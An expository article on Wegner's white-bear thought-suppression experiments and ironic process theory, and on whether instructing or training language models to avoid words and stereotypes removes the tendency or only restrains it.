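# Thought Suppression, Ironic Rebound and Trained Avoidance in Language Models

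## Suppressing a thought and training a model not to say something

Thought suppression is the deliberate attempt to keep a thought out of mind. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner began to study it experimentally in the 1980s, when he and his colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear for five minutes. He later argued that trying to avoid a thought can produce more of it, which psychologists call an ironic effect. A large part of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also involves avoidance, because developers instruct or train them not to produce certain words, topics and opinions. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have asked whether anything like the ironic effect occurs in these models.

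In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues left each student alone in a room with a tape recorder. They asked the student to say aloud everything that came to mind while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever the bear came to mind. Harvard University's web page *Thought Suppression* traces the bear to Dostoevsky's *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* (1863). The bear is a convenient target (the thought, word, topic or behaviour to avoid) because it frightens hardly anyone. Psychoanalytic accounts of repression deal mostly with threatening thoughts, so if a harmless thought is also hard to suppress, the difficulty must have some source other than threat.

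Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop voicing a stereotype, such as the idea that old people cannot use computers. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same questions, one with the stereotype and one without, and trains the model to favour the answers without it. Users who ask about their grandparents' new laptop then get answers free of the stereotype.

When the student stays silent about the bear, or the chatbot gives clean answers, the tendency to produce the target may be gone, or it may be intact but held back. An observer can't tell which while conditions stay the same. The difference shows when conditions change, above all under load, meaning a demand that competes with suppression, such as holding a nine-digit number in memory. Wegner's theory predicts ironic effects chiefly when the mind is busy in this way. What would count as load for a language model is disputed.

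Suppose the model voiced the stereotype in 20 of 100 answers before training and in 2 of 100 afterwards. Testers then give it a second, difficult task alongside the question.

- If the count stays at 2, the training may have removed the tendency, or it may have installed a restraint that this particular task does not disturb.
- A rise to 15 would be a lapse: the avoidance weakens and the behaviour moves back towards its untrained rate. That is hard to square with removal.
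- A rise to 35 would be an ironic effect, provided the untrained model does not also reach 35 when it faces the same second task. The training itself would then be adding to the behaviour that the developer wanted to prevent.

Even a lapse is a problem for the developer, because tests under easy conditions would make the model look safer than it is. An ironic effect would be more serious, because further training of the same kind might make the problem worse.

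### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the model breaks the probability of a whole text into a chain of predictions, each of which depends on everything before it:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. To write an answer, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

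Researchers usually report the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.1 becomes about −2.3, and 0.001 becomes about −6.9. This measure is useful for studying avoidance because it can detect changes too small to notice in the model's answers. If the probability of a forbidden word rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, its log-probability rises by 4.6, but a reader would almost never see the word in either case. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) relies on log-probabilities of single-token English words and acknowledges that these may not capture what happens when a model writes complete responses. The student's bell, by contrast, misses any thought that she doesn't notice or admit to.

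A model's layers sit between the input text and the output probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, describes them as sets of interconnected nodes that turn the input into progressively more abstract representations. In a model that processes images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces. Each connection between nodes has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. Activations are the numbers that the nodes compute while the model processes a particular text. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed across conversations after training.

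Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built around a mechanism called attention. For each position in the text, attention computes how much information to draw from each earlier position. A layer contains several such mechanisms side by side, called attention heads, and different heads can pick up different relations between words. A concept may be absent from a model's answer and still be present in its activations. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) searches for forbidden concepts in layers and attention heads with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect from activations whether a concept is represented.

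### How training shapes what a model says

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text where a chatbot would answer. Lambert prompts a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to write about governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

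Post-training covers all changes developers make to the weights after that first stage. It usually starts with examples of good answers, from which the model learns the question-and-answer format. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences. An optimisation procedure then changes the language model's weights to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. When another AI system compares the answers instead, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

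Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. It adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Lambert points out that both probabilities often fall during training, with the rejected answer's falling further.

Both methods are suitable for teaching avoidance because they include negative feedback. A rejected answer shows the model what to avoid, whereas an example of a good answer gives it something to imitate. Both methods lower the probability of unwanted output, but a standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so the output becomes less likely rather than impossible. Developers measure this probability on prompts that resemble the training data, and further tests are needed to find out how low it stays on other prompts.

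Lambert's account of post-training gives some reason to expect that training a model not to say something restrains the behaviour rather than removing it. According to his elicitation theory, post-training mostly amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. If this is right, behaviours that nobody chose to amplify may well remain in the model. However, he limits the theory to fairly light post-training, and thinks it fits less well where developers use large amounts of computing power at this stage. He also rejects the stronger superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and later learns little more than a style of answering. A finding about a lightly tuned research model may therefore not carry over to a leading commercial one.

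### Avoidance by instruction and by training

In instructed avoidance, a model avoids a target because the prompt contains a ban on it. In trained avoidance, the prompt contains no ban, and the model avoids the target because training changed its weights.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a good example of instructed avoidance. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which one reward signal tended to score answers with creatures above answers to the same problem without them. The habit spread to conversations without that personality selected. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, and employees who tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, soon noticed that it mentioned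 goblins too, so OpenAI added a ban to the instructions that Codex sends to the model. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the ban also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who would rather keep the creatures. This is possible because the ban is an instruction, which doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone who deletes it gets the model back exactly as training left it, so no experiment is needed to know that instructed avoidance leaves the tendency in place.

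The chatbot trained not to voice a stereotype is an example of trained avoidance. Training changed weights across a vast number of the model's connections, so there is no instruction in the prompt to delete. It may have removed the stereotype from the model or only kept the model from expressing it.

OpenAI also changed the training to reduce mentions of goblins, withdrawing the reward signal and filtering out training data with creature words. A model that seldom mentions goblins as a result would, like the chatbot, avoid them without a ban in the prompt, but the training method would be different. Filtering removes examples from which a model could pick up the habit, whereas preference training presents the unwanted answer and marks it as the worse of two. If avoidance can backfire in models at all, preference training looks more like suppression because it includes the unwanted answer.

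Some work combines training with instruction. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) uses AI feedback to train chatbots to follow instructions to avoid one topic and discuss another, such as British universities instead of American ones. This training changes the weights, but it teaches the model to obey such bans in general. Each particular ban still comes from the prompt, so this is instructed avoidance aided by training.

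The distinction affects which controls an experiment needs. A ban has to name its target, and mentioning a word tends to make it more likely in the text that follows, whether or not it is forbidden (priming by mention). A researcher who finds that "do not mention elephants" makes elephants more likely therefore needs to compare that prompt with a neutral sentence about elephants. Tests of trained avoidance do not have this problem as long as the prompts leave the target out. In the white-bear task, the experimenter has to say "white bear" to forbid it, so in that respect the student is more like a model with a ban in its prompt than like the trained chatbot.

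### During suppression and after it

"Ironic effect" covers two separate findings about people. In immediate enhancement, people think about the target more while suppressing it than a comparison group does. In rebound, they think about it more after suppression has ended than a group that never suppressed it. Wegner and colleagues made this distinction at the start of the field, in 1987, when they wrote of "immediate and delayed tendencies" towards preoccupation with the thought. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic effects of thought suppression*, likewise use "rebound" only for the effect after suppression ends.

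Popular accounts merge immediate enhancement, in which the thought comes more often during suppression, with rebound, in which it comes more often afterward. They say that trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of it more, but seldom say when, or compared with whom. The timing matters in practice. A surgeon who needs to keep a quarrel out of her mind during an operation has reason to fear immediate enhancement, but can tolerate a rebound on the drive home. For someone trying to get over a lost love, the rebound may be the greater worry.

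The comparison group matters as well. Suppose the student rings her bell four times in five minutes. She has failed to keep the bear out completely, but we can't tell whether this is an ironic effect without knowing how often people ring when they aren't told to suppress the thought. Researchers have used two kinds of comparison group. A free-thought group may think about anything, including the bear, while a concentration control is told to think about the bear. Wang and colleagues define the ironic effect relative to the concentration control. This is a demanding standard for immediate enhancement, because people trying to avoid the bear must think of it more than people trying to think of it.

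Research on language models often uses these terms less carefully. *Don't Think of the White Bear* uses the term "ironic rebound" and proposes looking for its cause in how models process negation instructions. If the forbidden word becomes more likely while the ban is still in the prompt, the comparable human finding is immediate enhancement rather than rebound. A test for rebound would have to lift the ban partway through a conversation and compare what follows with a conversation that never contained one. Even then, the old ban would remain in the text the model reads unless the tester deleted it, and deleting it would leave nothing to cause a rebound. With trained avoidance, it is even harder to say when suppression has ended, because the changed weights affect every conversation. The nearest equivalent would be to undo the avoidance by further training and see whether the behaviour becomes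 more frequent than it was before the avoidance training.

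## The white-bear experiments and the rebound after suppression

The best-known result in this field comes from a comparison between two groups of 17 introductory psychology students at Trinity University in Texas. After a practice period, each student did the five-minute suppression task and a five-minute expression task, in which the student had to try to think of a white bear and ring the bell in the same way. One group did the suppression task first, and the other started with the expression task.

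Wegner and colleagues counted a thought of the bear whenever a student rang the bell, mentioned the bear, or did both at once. The table gives the average number of thoughts per student in each five-minute period, and the last column is the total of the three measures.

| Task | Bell with mention | Bell only | Mention only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, done first | 1.36 | 4.71 | 0.23 | 6.3 |
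| Suppression, after expression | 2.75 | 4.09 | 0.43 | 7.3 |
| Expression, done first | 6.96 | 4.86 | 4.56 | 16.4 |
| Expression, after suppression | 8.00 | 7.71 | 6.35 | 22.1 |

Students who had just suppressed thoughts of the bear thought of it about 22 times during expression, compared with about 16 times for those who began with expression, a difference known as the rebound.

Suppression partly worked while it lasted. The count averaged 6.8 across the two groups during suppression, against 19.2 during expression. But students still thought of the bear more than once a minute, and many said aloud that they found the task difficult or puzzling. They typically announced that they would think of something else, and then kept the bear out of mind while they were talking. The thought tended to return when they finished a sentence and fell silent.

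The 1987 experiment by Wegner and colleagues therefore gives no evidence of immediate enhancement. It also had no free-thought group and did not put anyone under cognitive load, which a test of Wegner's later theory would require. Clark, Ball and Pape added a free-thought comparison in *An experimental investigation of thought suppression* (1991). They played people a taped story and asked one group not to think about it, while two control groups could think about anything. The suppression group reported fewer thoughts about the tape than the controls did, so this study did not show immediate enhancement either.

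### How strong the first result is

The evidence for the rebound in this experiment is modest. Researchers judge a difference between groups by an F statistic, which compares it with the variation within the groups, and by a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if suppression had no effect. The gap between 22.1 and 16.4 gave an F(1, 32) of 5.05 and a p-value of about 0.03. The customary cut-off is 0.05, so somewhat different counts from a few students could have pushed the p-value above it. The evidence for the drop during suppression is much stronger, with an F of 41 and a p-value below 0.0001.

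The design also has a weakness, because the 22 thoughts come from students doing their second task and the 16 from students doing their first. The groups therefore differed in how much practice they had, as well as in whether they had suppressed anything. Practice does seem to matter. Wegner and colleagues mention a follow-up in which students who had no chance to practise thinking aloud reported fewer bear thoughts during suppression, perhaps because people need to feel comfortable with the procedure before they will admit to failing at it. But practice should also have raised the count for students who suppressed second, and their 7.3 thoughts were not reliably more than the 6.3 of those who suppressed first.

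Bell rings per minute rose over the five minutes of expression that followed suppression. They fell in the other three periods, as one would expect if the students were getting tired or bored with bears. This difference in trend was significant (p < 0.02) and suggests that suppression had an after-effect that grew as the students talked.

Wegner and colleagues also looked for signs of the rebound in the correlation between how often students thought of the bear in one period and how often they did in the other. The correlation was 0.55 among students who expressed first and −0.10 among those who suppressed first. Wegner and colleagues reported the difference as significant, but a standard comparison of two correlations from groups of 17 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. In a follow-up, three groups of ten all suppressed first. One group repeated the original procedure, another omitted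 the bell, and a third used the bell without talking. The correlation was again close to zero in each group, which makes it less likely that the bell created the pattern. But since nobody in the follow-up expressed first, it didn't test whether the rebound itself would occur without the bell.

The rebound appeared while the students were trying to think of the bear, so the experiment measured how easily a wanted thought came to mind, while the everyday worry is about unwanted ones. Wegner accepted a similar limit in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (2009), where he wrote that the rebound appears mainly when people give up suppressing or when someone encourages them to return to the thought.

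### Why the bear came back

Wegner and colleagues argued against explaining the rebound by psychological reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory that people want a thing more when someone restricts their freedom to have it. On this explanation, the ban on thinking about white bears made the thought more attractive, and the students indulged it once the ban ended. Wegner and colleagues objected that an order to think about a bear restricts freedom too. If reactance caused the rebound, students who were first told to think about the bear should have wanted to avoid the thought afterwards, and so should have suppressed it better than students who started with suppression. This effect should have been about as large as the rebound, but it did not occur.

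They also considered psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes from their behavior. A student who keeps thinking of the bear despite the ban might conclude that she must like thinking about it, and then do so more once she is allowed to. If so, the students who failed most often at suppression should have thought of the bear most often later. The correlation of −0.10 did not show this pattern. But with only 17 people, the estimate is very rough and compatible with true values from about −0.55 to 0.40, so it does little to refute the theory.

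In the explanation Wegner and colleagues preferred, the difficulty starts because "not a white bear" doesn't name anything to think about. The student has to find a substitute, and might choose the light switch. There isn't much to think about there, so her attention drifts and she asks herself what she is supposed to be doing. Remembering that she should not think of a white bear brings the bear back, and she has to find another substitute. After five minutes she has gone through the furniture, the experimenter, her plans for the evening and many memories, and using each as a substitute has linked it weakly to the bear.

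These links do little harm during suppression, but once the ban ends and the student is free to think about bears, almost anything she notices or remembers can remind her of one. A student who starts with expression builds up different links. She talks about zoos, the North Pole and big black noses, which are already related to bears, and she has no reason to connect the bear with the light switch. Wegner and colleagues called this explanation, in which the scattered distracters from the suppression period become reminders of the target, the negative-cuing hypothesis.

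### One distracter in place of many

The reminder account predicts that a student who uses a single distracter throughout will come away with fewer reminders and so have less of a rebound, though she may find suppression just as hard because one replacement gets dull quickly. Wegner and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. Two groups repeated the first experiment's procedure. A third group suppressed and then expressed, but the experimenter told these students, once, to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. Five recordings were too unclear to use, which left 15 students who expressed first, 17 who suppressed first without a distracter and 17 who suppressed first with the Volkswagen.

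During expression, the students who had suppressed without a distracter thought of the bear about 34 times, significantly more than those who began with expression (15.5 times) or those who had used the Volkswagen as a distracter (21 times). They also talked about the bear for longer, about 116 seconds compared with about 65 in each of the other groups, but the overall difference in time just missed significance.

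Thinking of the Volkswagen did not reliably help students suppress thoughts of the bear. They took the instruction seriously, mentioning the car three times on average for about seven seconds each, but thoughts of the bear kept returning. The reminder account predicted this result. An explanation that the car made the task generally easier would not fit, because the task was no easier.

If the car worked by taking the place of other distracters, the students who mentioned it most should have had the smallest rebound. But after Wegner and colleagues controlled for how often each student thought of the bear during suppression, mentioning the car more was weakly correlated with a larger rebound (0.33, not significant). They thought the group might be too small to tell.

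The students who suppressed without a distracter had about twice as many thoughts of the bear as the students who suppressed after expression, both during suppression and during expression. By chance, that group may have included more students who report their thoughts freely, in which case part of the apparent rebound has nothing to do with suppression. Wegner and colleagues raised this possibility and answered that the groups did not differ in how long they talked about the bear during suppression. This weakens the objection, but the rebound itself fell short of significance on that measure.

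The same finding makes reactance a plausible explanation again. Wegner and colleagues had rejected it because students who expressed the thought first were no better at suppressing it afterwards. In the second experiment, students who expressed the thought first were significantly better at suppressing it, at least by the number of thoughts. Wegner and colleagues wrote that they could not explain this result. It may have been chance, but it is what reactance predicts, and it greatly weakens their objection.

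### Moods as reminders

If distracters turn into reminders, the rebound should be larger when the reminders are still present. Wegner and colleagues had suggested in 1987 that a change of surroundings might prevent the rebound. Wenzlaff, Klein and Wegner (1991), in *The Role of Thought Suppression in the Bonding of Thought and Mood*, describe a test of this idea. Students suppressed a thought while they watched slides on one theme, such as classroom scenes. The rebound did not occur if the slides then changed to household appliances, but it did when the classroom scenes came back.

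Wenzlaff and colleagues reasoned that a mood, like a classroom, could bring back a suppressed thought. A sad person looking for a distraction will mostly think of sad things, so being sad again later should bring back the bear. They asked 112 students to write down their thoughts for nine minutes while either suppressing or expressing thoughts of a white bear. Music put each student in either a good mood (Brazilian songs or a jazz version of Bach) or a low one (Prokofiev or the pianist Keith Jarrett). After 15 minutes of anagrams, every student spent another nine minutes trying to think of the bear, with music that produced either the same mood as before or the opposite one.

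Students who had suppressed the bear mentioned it more in this later period than students who had expressed it before. They mentioned it most when the mood was the same in both periods. For students who had expressed the bear both times, a change of mood made no difference. The statistical evidence for this interaction was much stronger than any evidence for the rebound in 1987 (F(1, 108) = 7.92, p = 0.006). A rebound still appeared when the mood changed. This is compatible with the reminder account, because the laboratory still contained many other things that the students might have used as distracters.

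In the written thoughts, those next to each mention of the bear matched the mood of the music, gloomy or cheerful, much more during suppression than during expression. Wenzlaff and colleagues found that thoughts just after a mention matched the mood no more closely than thoughts just before it, although a closer match might be expected just after a mention, when a person looks for a distracter. They pointed out that a single thought often stood between two mentions, and so counted as coming both after one and before the next.

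They also found the link between failures and later thoughts that had been missing in 1987. Among students whose mood stayed the same, those who mentioned the bear more during suppression also mentioned it more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54). Self-perception theory also predicts this link, but it doesn't explain why the link disappeared when the music changed. The reminder account does, because it holds that each failure ties the bear to another distracter influenced by the current mood, and that these distracters remind people of the bear only when the mood returns.

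A second experiment, with 84 students, tested whether thinking of the bear would bring back the mood in which students had suppressed it. Music set a good, neutral or low mood during the first period only. Everyone then spent the second period thinking of the bear in silence, after which Wenzlaff and colleagues measured mood again. Students who had suppressed the thought to gloomy music ended up in a lower mood than any other group, and those who had suppressed it to cheerful music ended up in a better one. Students who had expressed the thought in the first period showed no return of their earlier mood. Wenzlaff and colleagues saw a possible trap for people with depression, who often suppress bad thoughts when they already feel bad. The thought and the mood would later bring each other back, so they advised against using direct suppression to deal with negative thoughts. This advice extrapolates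 far from an experiment in which students suppressed thoughts of a bear for nine minutes.

The rebound in these mood experiments depends on a different comparison from the one in 1987. Everyone now did the expression task last, which removes the difference in practice, but the control group had already spent nine minutes writing about white bears and may have run out of things to write. In the second experiment, the control group's mentions fell from 22.4 in the first period to 15.5 in the second. Students who had suppressed the bear then mentioned it 22.6 times, more than the control group did in the second period but about as often as it had in the first. The 1987 experiment compared suppressors with students who were new to expression, and by that standard there was no rebound here. This comparison is rough because music was playing in the first period but not in the second.

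The effect of matching moods does not have this problem, because it appears in comparisons among students who had all suppressed thoughts of the bear. It is therefore better evidence for the reminder account than the size of the rebound, although it comes from Wegner and his collaborators, who had proposed the account.

Explanations based on motive persist, however. *A motivational model of post-suppressional rebound* proposes, in an idea close to self-perception, that people who find suppression difficult normally take the difficulty as a sign that they want to do the forbidden thing, and the rebound satisfies that want. In support, it reports that the rebound disappears when people can blame the difficulty on something external. The reminder account does not easily explain this result, because a student who fails to suppress the bear should link it to the light switch whatever she blames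 for her failure. The motivational account does not easily explain the music result, because there is no obvious reason why a want created by suppression should be stronger when the original mood returns. Both mechanisms could contribute, and neither the 1987 experiments nor the mood experiments separate them.

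## Ironic process theory and the role of mental load

In 1987, students thought of the bear much less while suppressing the thought than while expressing it. In *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), Wegner proposed that such partial success depends on spare mental capacity, and that when another task uses up that capacity, trying to suppress a thought can itself bring it to mind. Leftover reminders could explain why the bear came back after suppression, but not why people would think of something more while they are still trying to avoid it.

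### Two searches with different costs

The theory covers mental control in general, including attempts to concentrate, cheer up or fall asleep. Each attempt starts two processes. The operating process searches for thoughts and sensations that fit the state the person wants, and the monitoring process searches for signs that she is failing to reach it. In *Why the Mind Wanders*, Wegner likens them to the "operate" and "test" units of earlier models of control, in which one part makes a change and another checks whether the change worked.

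For a student who is trying not to think of a white bear, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The decision to avoid the bear starts both processes.
2. The operating process searches for something other than a bear, and the student turns her attention to, say, the light switch. She is aware of doing this, and it takes effort.
3. Meanwhile, the monitoring process checks material from her memory and senses that has not yet reached consciousness. She is unaware of this, and it takes little effort.
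4. If the monitoring process comes across the bear, it restarts the operating process, which looks for another distracter.

Checking for a thought primes it, so it comes to mind more easily, much as someone looking for a friend's red coat starts to notice other red coats. The monitoring process therefore makes the bear slightly more accessible for as long as the student wants to avoid thinking about it. While she has mental capacity to spare, the operating process usually supplies enough distracters to outweigh this effect.

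Mental load upsets the balance between the two processes because one needs more capacity than the other. The operating process has to find one distracter after another, which draws on the same limited capacity that people need for remembering digits or answering quickly, so a second task can interrupt it. The monitoring process needs much less because it only watches for a single known item. It also has to keep running through interruptions, because its function is to restart the operating process after attention has slipped. According to Wegner, it continues until the person gives up the intention to suppress.

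*Involuntary Entry Into Consciousness From the Activation of Sets*, a paper on thoughts that arise against people's intentions, gives another reason why suppression is fragile. The operating process can bring things into consciousness but cannot shut anything out. The student avoids thinking of the bear only while something else occupies their mind, and mental load keeps the process from supplying other thoughts.

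However, the second task might help a student suppress the thought, because while she recites nine digits to herself she is thinking about something other than a bear. Wegner wrote in 2009 that people suppress thoughts quite successfully when they have time and become absorbed in their distractions. The theory therefore requires a load that uses up capacity without absorbing the person, but its description of the two processes does not let us predict which tasks will do that.

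### What should happen during suppression and after it

The theory predicts that suppression will mostly work without mental load, with occasional intrusions because the monitoring process never stops. This fits the 1987 results, since participants in those experiments had no second task. Under load, the theory predicts immediate enhancement, meaning that the unwanted thought comes to mind more often during suppression than if the person had not tried to suppress it.

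When someone tries to concentrate on the bear, the operating process looks for the bear and the monitoring process looks for anything else, which is the reverse of suppression. Load should therefore make her think less about the bear and more about other things. If a study uses concentration as the control for suppression, part of any gap between the two groups under load may come from the control group failing to concentrate.

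Wegner expected the ironic effect to be stronger in suppression than in concentration, because the monitoring process looks for only one thing during suppression but for everything except the target during concentration. The forbidden thought also reminds people of what they are supposed to avoid. By similar reasoning, trying to avoid many things at once should divide the monitoring among them and weaken the effect for each. Wegner suggested in 2009 that this may be why people who try to forget many items at once have some success.

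The theory doesn't by itself predict a rebound. When the student stops trying to suppress thoughts of the bear, the process monitoring for them should stop too. In the expression period of the 1987 experiment, both groups were told to think of the bear, so both should have had the same two processes at work. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from a lasting effect of the earlier suppression.

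One possible explanation for the rebound is Wegner's reminder account, in which the distracters become linked to the bear. *Taming the white bear*, a paper on reactance and suppression, lists others. For example, suppression could repeatedly prime the thought, and the priming could outlast the suppression, or the person might never complete the goal of suppressing the thought, which could keep it accessible. Several of these explanations don't require a monitoring process, so a rebound is weak evidence for one. Immediate enhancement and the rebound also seem to depend on different conditions. In the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, immediate enhancement appeared only under mental load, while the rebound appeared with or without it.

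### Forbidden words under time pressure

Wegner and Erber (1992), in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts*, had already tested the effect of load with a word-association task. They asked people either to think or not to think about a word such as "house", then to give an association to each of a series of prompts. Some prompts were related to that word ("home") and others were not ("adult"). To create load, they made some people answer quickly.

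People trying not to think of "house" gave it as an answer to related prompts more often under time pressure than without it. Under time pressure, they also gave it more often than people who were trying to think of it. Wegner and Erber called this heightened availability hyperaccessibility.

Forgetting the instructions under time pressure does not by itself explain the result. If both groups had forgotten, they should have answered alike, but the suppressors gave the forbidden word, "house", more often than the concentrators. It is still unclear how much of this gap came from suppressors saying "house" unusually often and how much from concentrators saying it unusually rarely. Finding out would require a group with the same time pressure and no instruction about the word. The increase from unhurried to hurried suppressors could be a return towards the rate at which people would answer "home"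 with "house" without any instruction.

Word association also mixes thinking with speaking, since a person might think of "house" whether or not they are rushed, but fail to hold it back only when rushed. The second experiment in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* avoids this problem because people didn't have to produce the word. They named the colours in which words appeared, a version of the Stroop task, and the mental load this time was a number to remember. When a word's meaning comes to mind easily, it draws attention away from the colour and slows the answer.

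Under high load, people suppressing "house" were slower to name its colour than the colours of unrelated words, or even of a related word such as "home". People under low load showed no such difference, and neither did those concentrating on the word. Wegner's theory predicts the result for suppression, but it also predicts at least a small ironic effect in concentration, with slower answers to the words that people were not trying to think about. Wegner acknowledged that this effect was missing and needed further study.

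It did appear a year later, in a colour-naming experiment by Wegner, Erber and Zanakos, reported in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993). Each person spent five minutes writing five or six sentences about a personal success or failure, and another five either thinking about the episode or trying not to. While following this instruction, they pressed keys to show whether words on a screen were red or blue. Before each word they saw a two-digit or five-digit number to remember and then say aloud. The target word, "success" or "failure", appeared 8 times among 64 unrelated words.

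While remembering five digits, people who were trying to think about the episode responded more slowly to unrelated words than to the target. If they had forgotten the instruction, they would have responded equally fast to both, so the reversal supports the idea that they were monitoring for other things. Among people who were trying not to think about the episode, the load made the target more accessible, as the theory predicts. Average reaction times were all between about 450 and 520 milliseconds, so the differences were only hundredths of a second. These differences may show which words were ready to come to mind, but they don't show that people consciously thought of those words more.

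### Moods, prejudices and movements

In the first experiment in the 1993 paper, people recalled a happy or a sad event while trying to make their mood positive, trying to make it negative, or following no instruction. Those without a mental load succeeded in changing their mood. Those who had to rehearse a nine-digit number failed, and reported that their mood had shifted in the opposite direction. This reversal is stronger evidence for the theory than a failure of control alone, which would have left their mood where the memory had put it. However, the moods were self-reported, and a mood is harder to measure than how often someone thinks of a bear.

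In the chapter that presents his theory, Wegner also describes an experiment he ran with Erber and Bowman that is closer to the concerns of chatbot developers. People heard the beginnings of sentences, such as "Women who go out with lots of men are", and completed them. One group had been asked to try not to be sexist, and the other had no such instruction. They had to complete some sentences at once and had up to ten seconds for others. Coders then rated which completions were sexist. For example, "cheap" would count as sexist, but "popular" would not.

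With time to think, the group trying not to be sexist gave far fewer sexist completions than the comparison group. When both groups had to answer at once, the group trying not to be sexist gave significantly more. This held for men and women, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes. Because the comparison group answered under the same time pressure without trying to avoid anything, the result is an ironic effect, in which trying to avoid sexist completions increased them, and not just a lapse in control.

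The sexism result does not prove that a monitoring process was the cause. Priming by mention could also explain it, because only one group's instruction mentioned sexism, and people in a hurry might have been primed by the instruction without being able to follow it. Priming is a harder explanation for the mood result, because the instruction mentioned feeling good and people then felt bad.

Later experiments extended the idea to movement and sleep. When people hold a weight on a string and try to stop it from swinging in one direction, it often swings that way, especially if they are counting backwards from 1,000 in threes. Golfers under mental load who try not to overshoot a putt overshoot more often, and people trying to fall asleep quickly have particular trouble when Sousa marches are playing. Wegner presented these results as support for the theory, but acknowledged that ironic effects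 are often small and that producing them in the laboratory often takes artificial loads or time pressure. He also wrote that the return of a thought during suppression appears only sporadically when people report what they are thinking. Most of the evidence that suppression immediately strengthens a thought therefore comes from what people blurt out or how fast they respond.

### Is monitoring automatic?

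The account so far assumes that the monitoring process keeps working under the load that disrupts the operating process. Wegner's descriptions differ on how automatic monitoring is. *When the Antidote is the Poison* calls it "an unconscious, automatic search", whereas the chapter says only that it resembles an automatic process and is relatively undemanding. Load would not affect a fully automatic process, but it could weaken one that requires even a little mental effort. In that case, an ironic effect would appear only when load weakened the operating process more than monitoring, and a very heavy load might disable both and eliminate the effect.

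Brain research offers some support for the existence of a monitor. Wegner points to an electrical signal that appears when people make mistakes in reaction-time tasks. It peaks about a tenth of a second after muscles become active in the limb that is about to make the mistake, and it is stronger when people are trying hard to be accurate. This suggests that the brain checks for errors very quickly. The theory also claims that checking for an error makes the error more likely, but the signal does not show this.

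Four experiments tested the side effect more directly with a lexical-decision task, in which people decide as fast as they can whether each string of letters is a real word. They respond faster to words that are already active in their minds. The task gives them few clues about what result the experimenter expects; such clues had compromised earlier evidence. Monitoring for a word primed it, as Wegner's theory requires. The priming did not depend on the interval between one stimulus and the next, which is some evidence that the process is automatic, because deliberate expectations usually take time to build up.

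In the same experiments, however, people could increase the priming when they chose to, and a mental load reduced it. Neither result fits a process that runs automatically and without effort. People could also prevent the priming when instructed to, but not under a mental load. This resembles what the theory predicts for suppression, although it might only be a lapse in following the instruction.

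Another set of four experiments also casts doubt on the strong version. They measured how readily people later used a phrase to complete a fragment. Suppressing the phrase made it more accessible afterwards, but deliberate monitoring had as large an effect as unconscious monitoring. Adding a second task during suppression made the phrase less accessible later, although a monitoring process unaffected by mental load should have kept priming it. Because people were tested after suppression had ended, this result is more relevant to the rebound than to immediate enhancement.

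These experiments make it unlikely that the monitoring process is fully automatic. The theory can still hold if monitoring merely takes less mental capacity than the operating process, but its predictions become less definite. If load halves the priming and almost stops the search for distracters, the target should still become more accessible. If load weakens both equally, the theory gives no reason to expect an ironic effect. Researchers would need to measure both processes under the same load to tell these cases apart, and a failure to find immediate enhancement could always mean that the load was too light or too heavy.

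### Inferring a wish from the difficulty

The main rival explanation of the rebound is the motivational account of the psychologists Jens Förster and Nira Liberman, which doesn't require a monitoring process. They propose that people take the difficulty of suppression as a sign that they want to think about the target. The best evidence for this account is that the rebound disappears when people can attribute the difficulty to something else.

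Ironic process theory doesn't explain why it should matter what the student blames for her difficulty. Monitoring should prime the bear equally whether she thinks that she is fond of bears or that the task is hard for everyone. The finding that blame does matter therefore favours Förster and Liberman's account as at least a partial explanation of the rebound.

Mental load could test their account further. A student who has been rehearsing nine digits can easily blame the digits for her failure to suppress the bear, so she should be less inclined to infer that she wants to think about it, and her rebound should be smaller. Wang and colleagues found that the rebound occurs regardless of load, which does not fit this prediction well. But their finding counts against the account only if people did blame the digits, and an experimenter would have to ask them whether they did.

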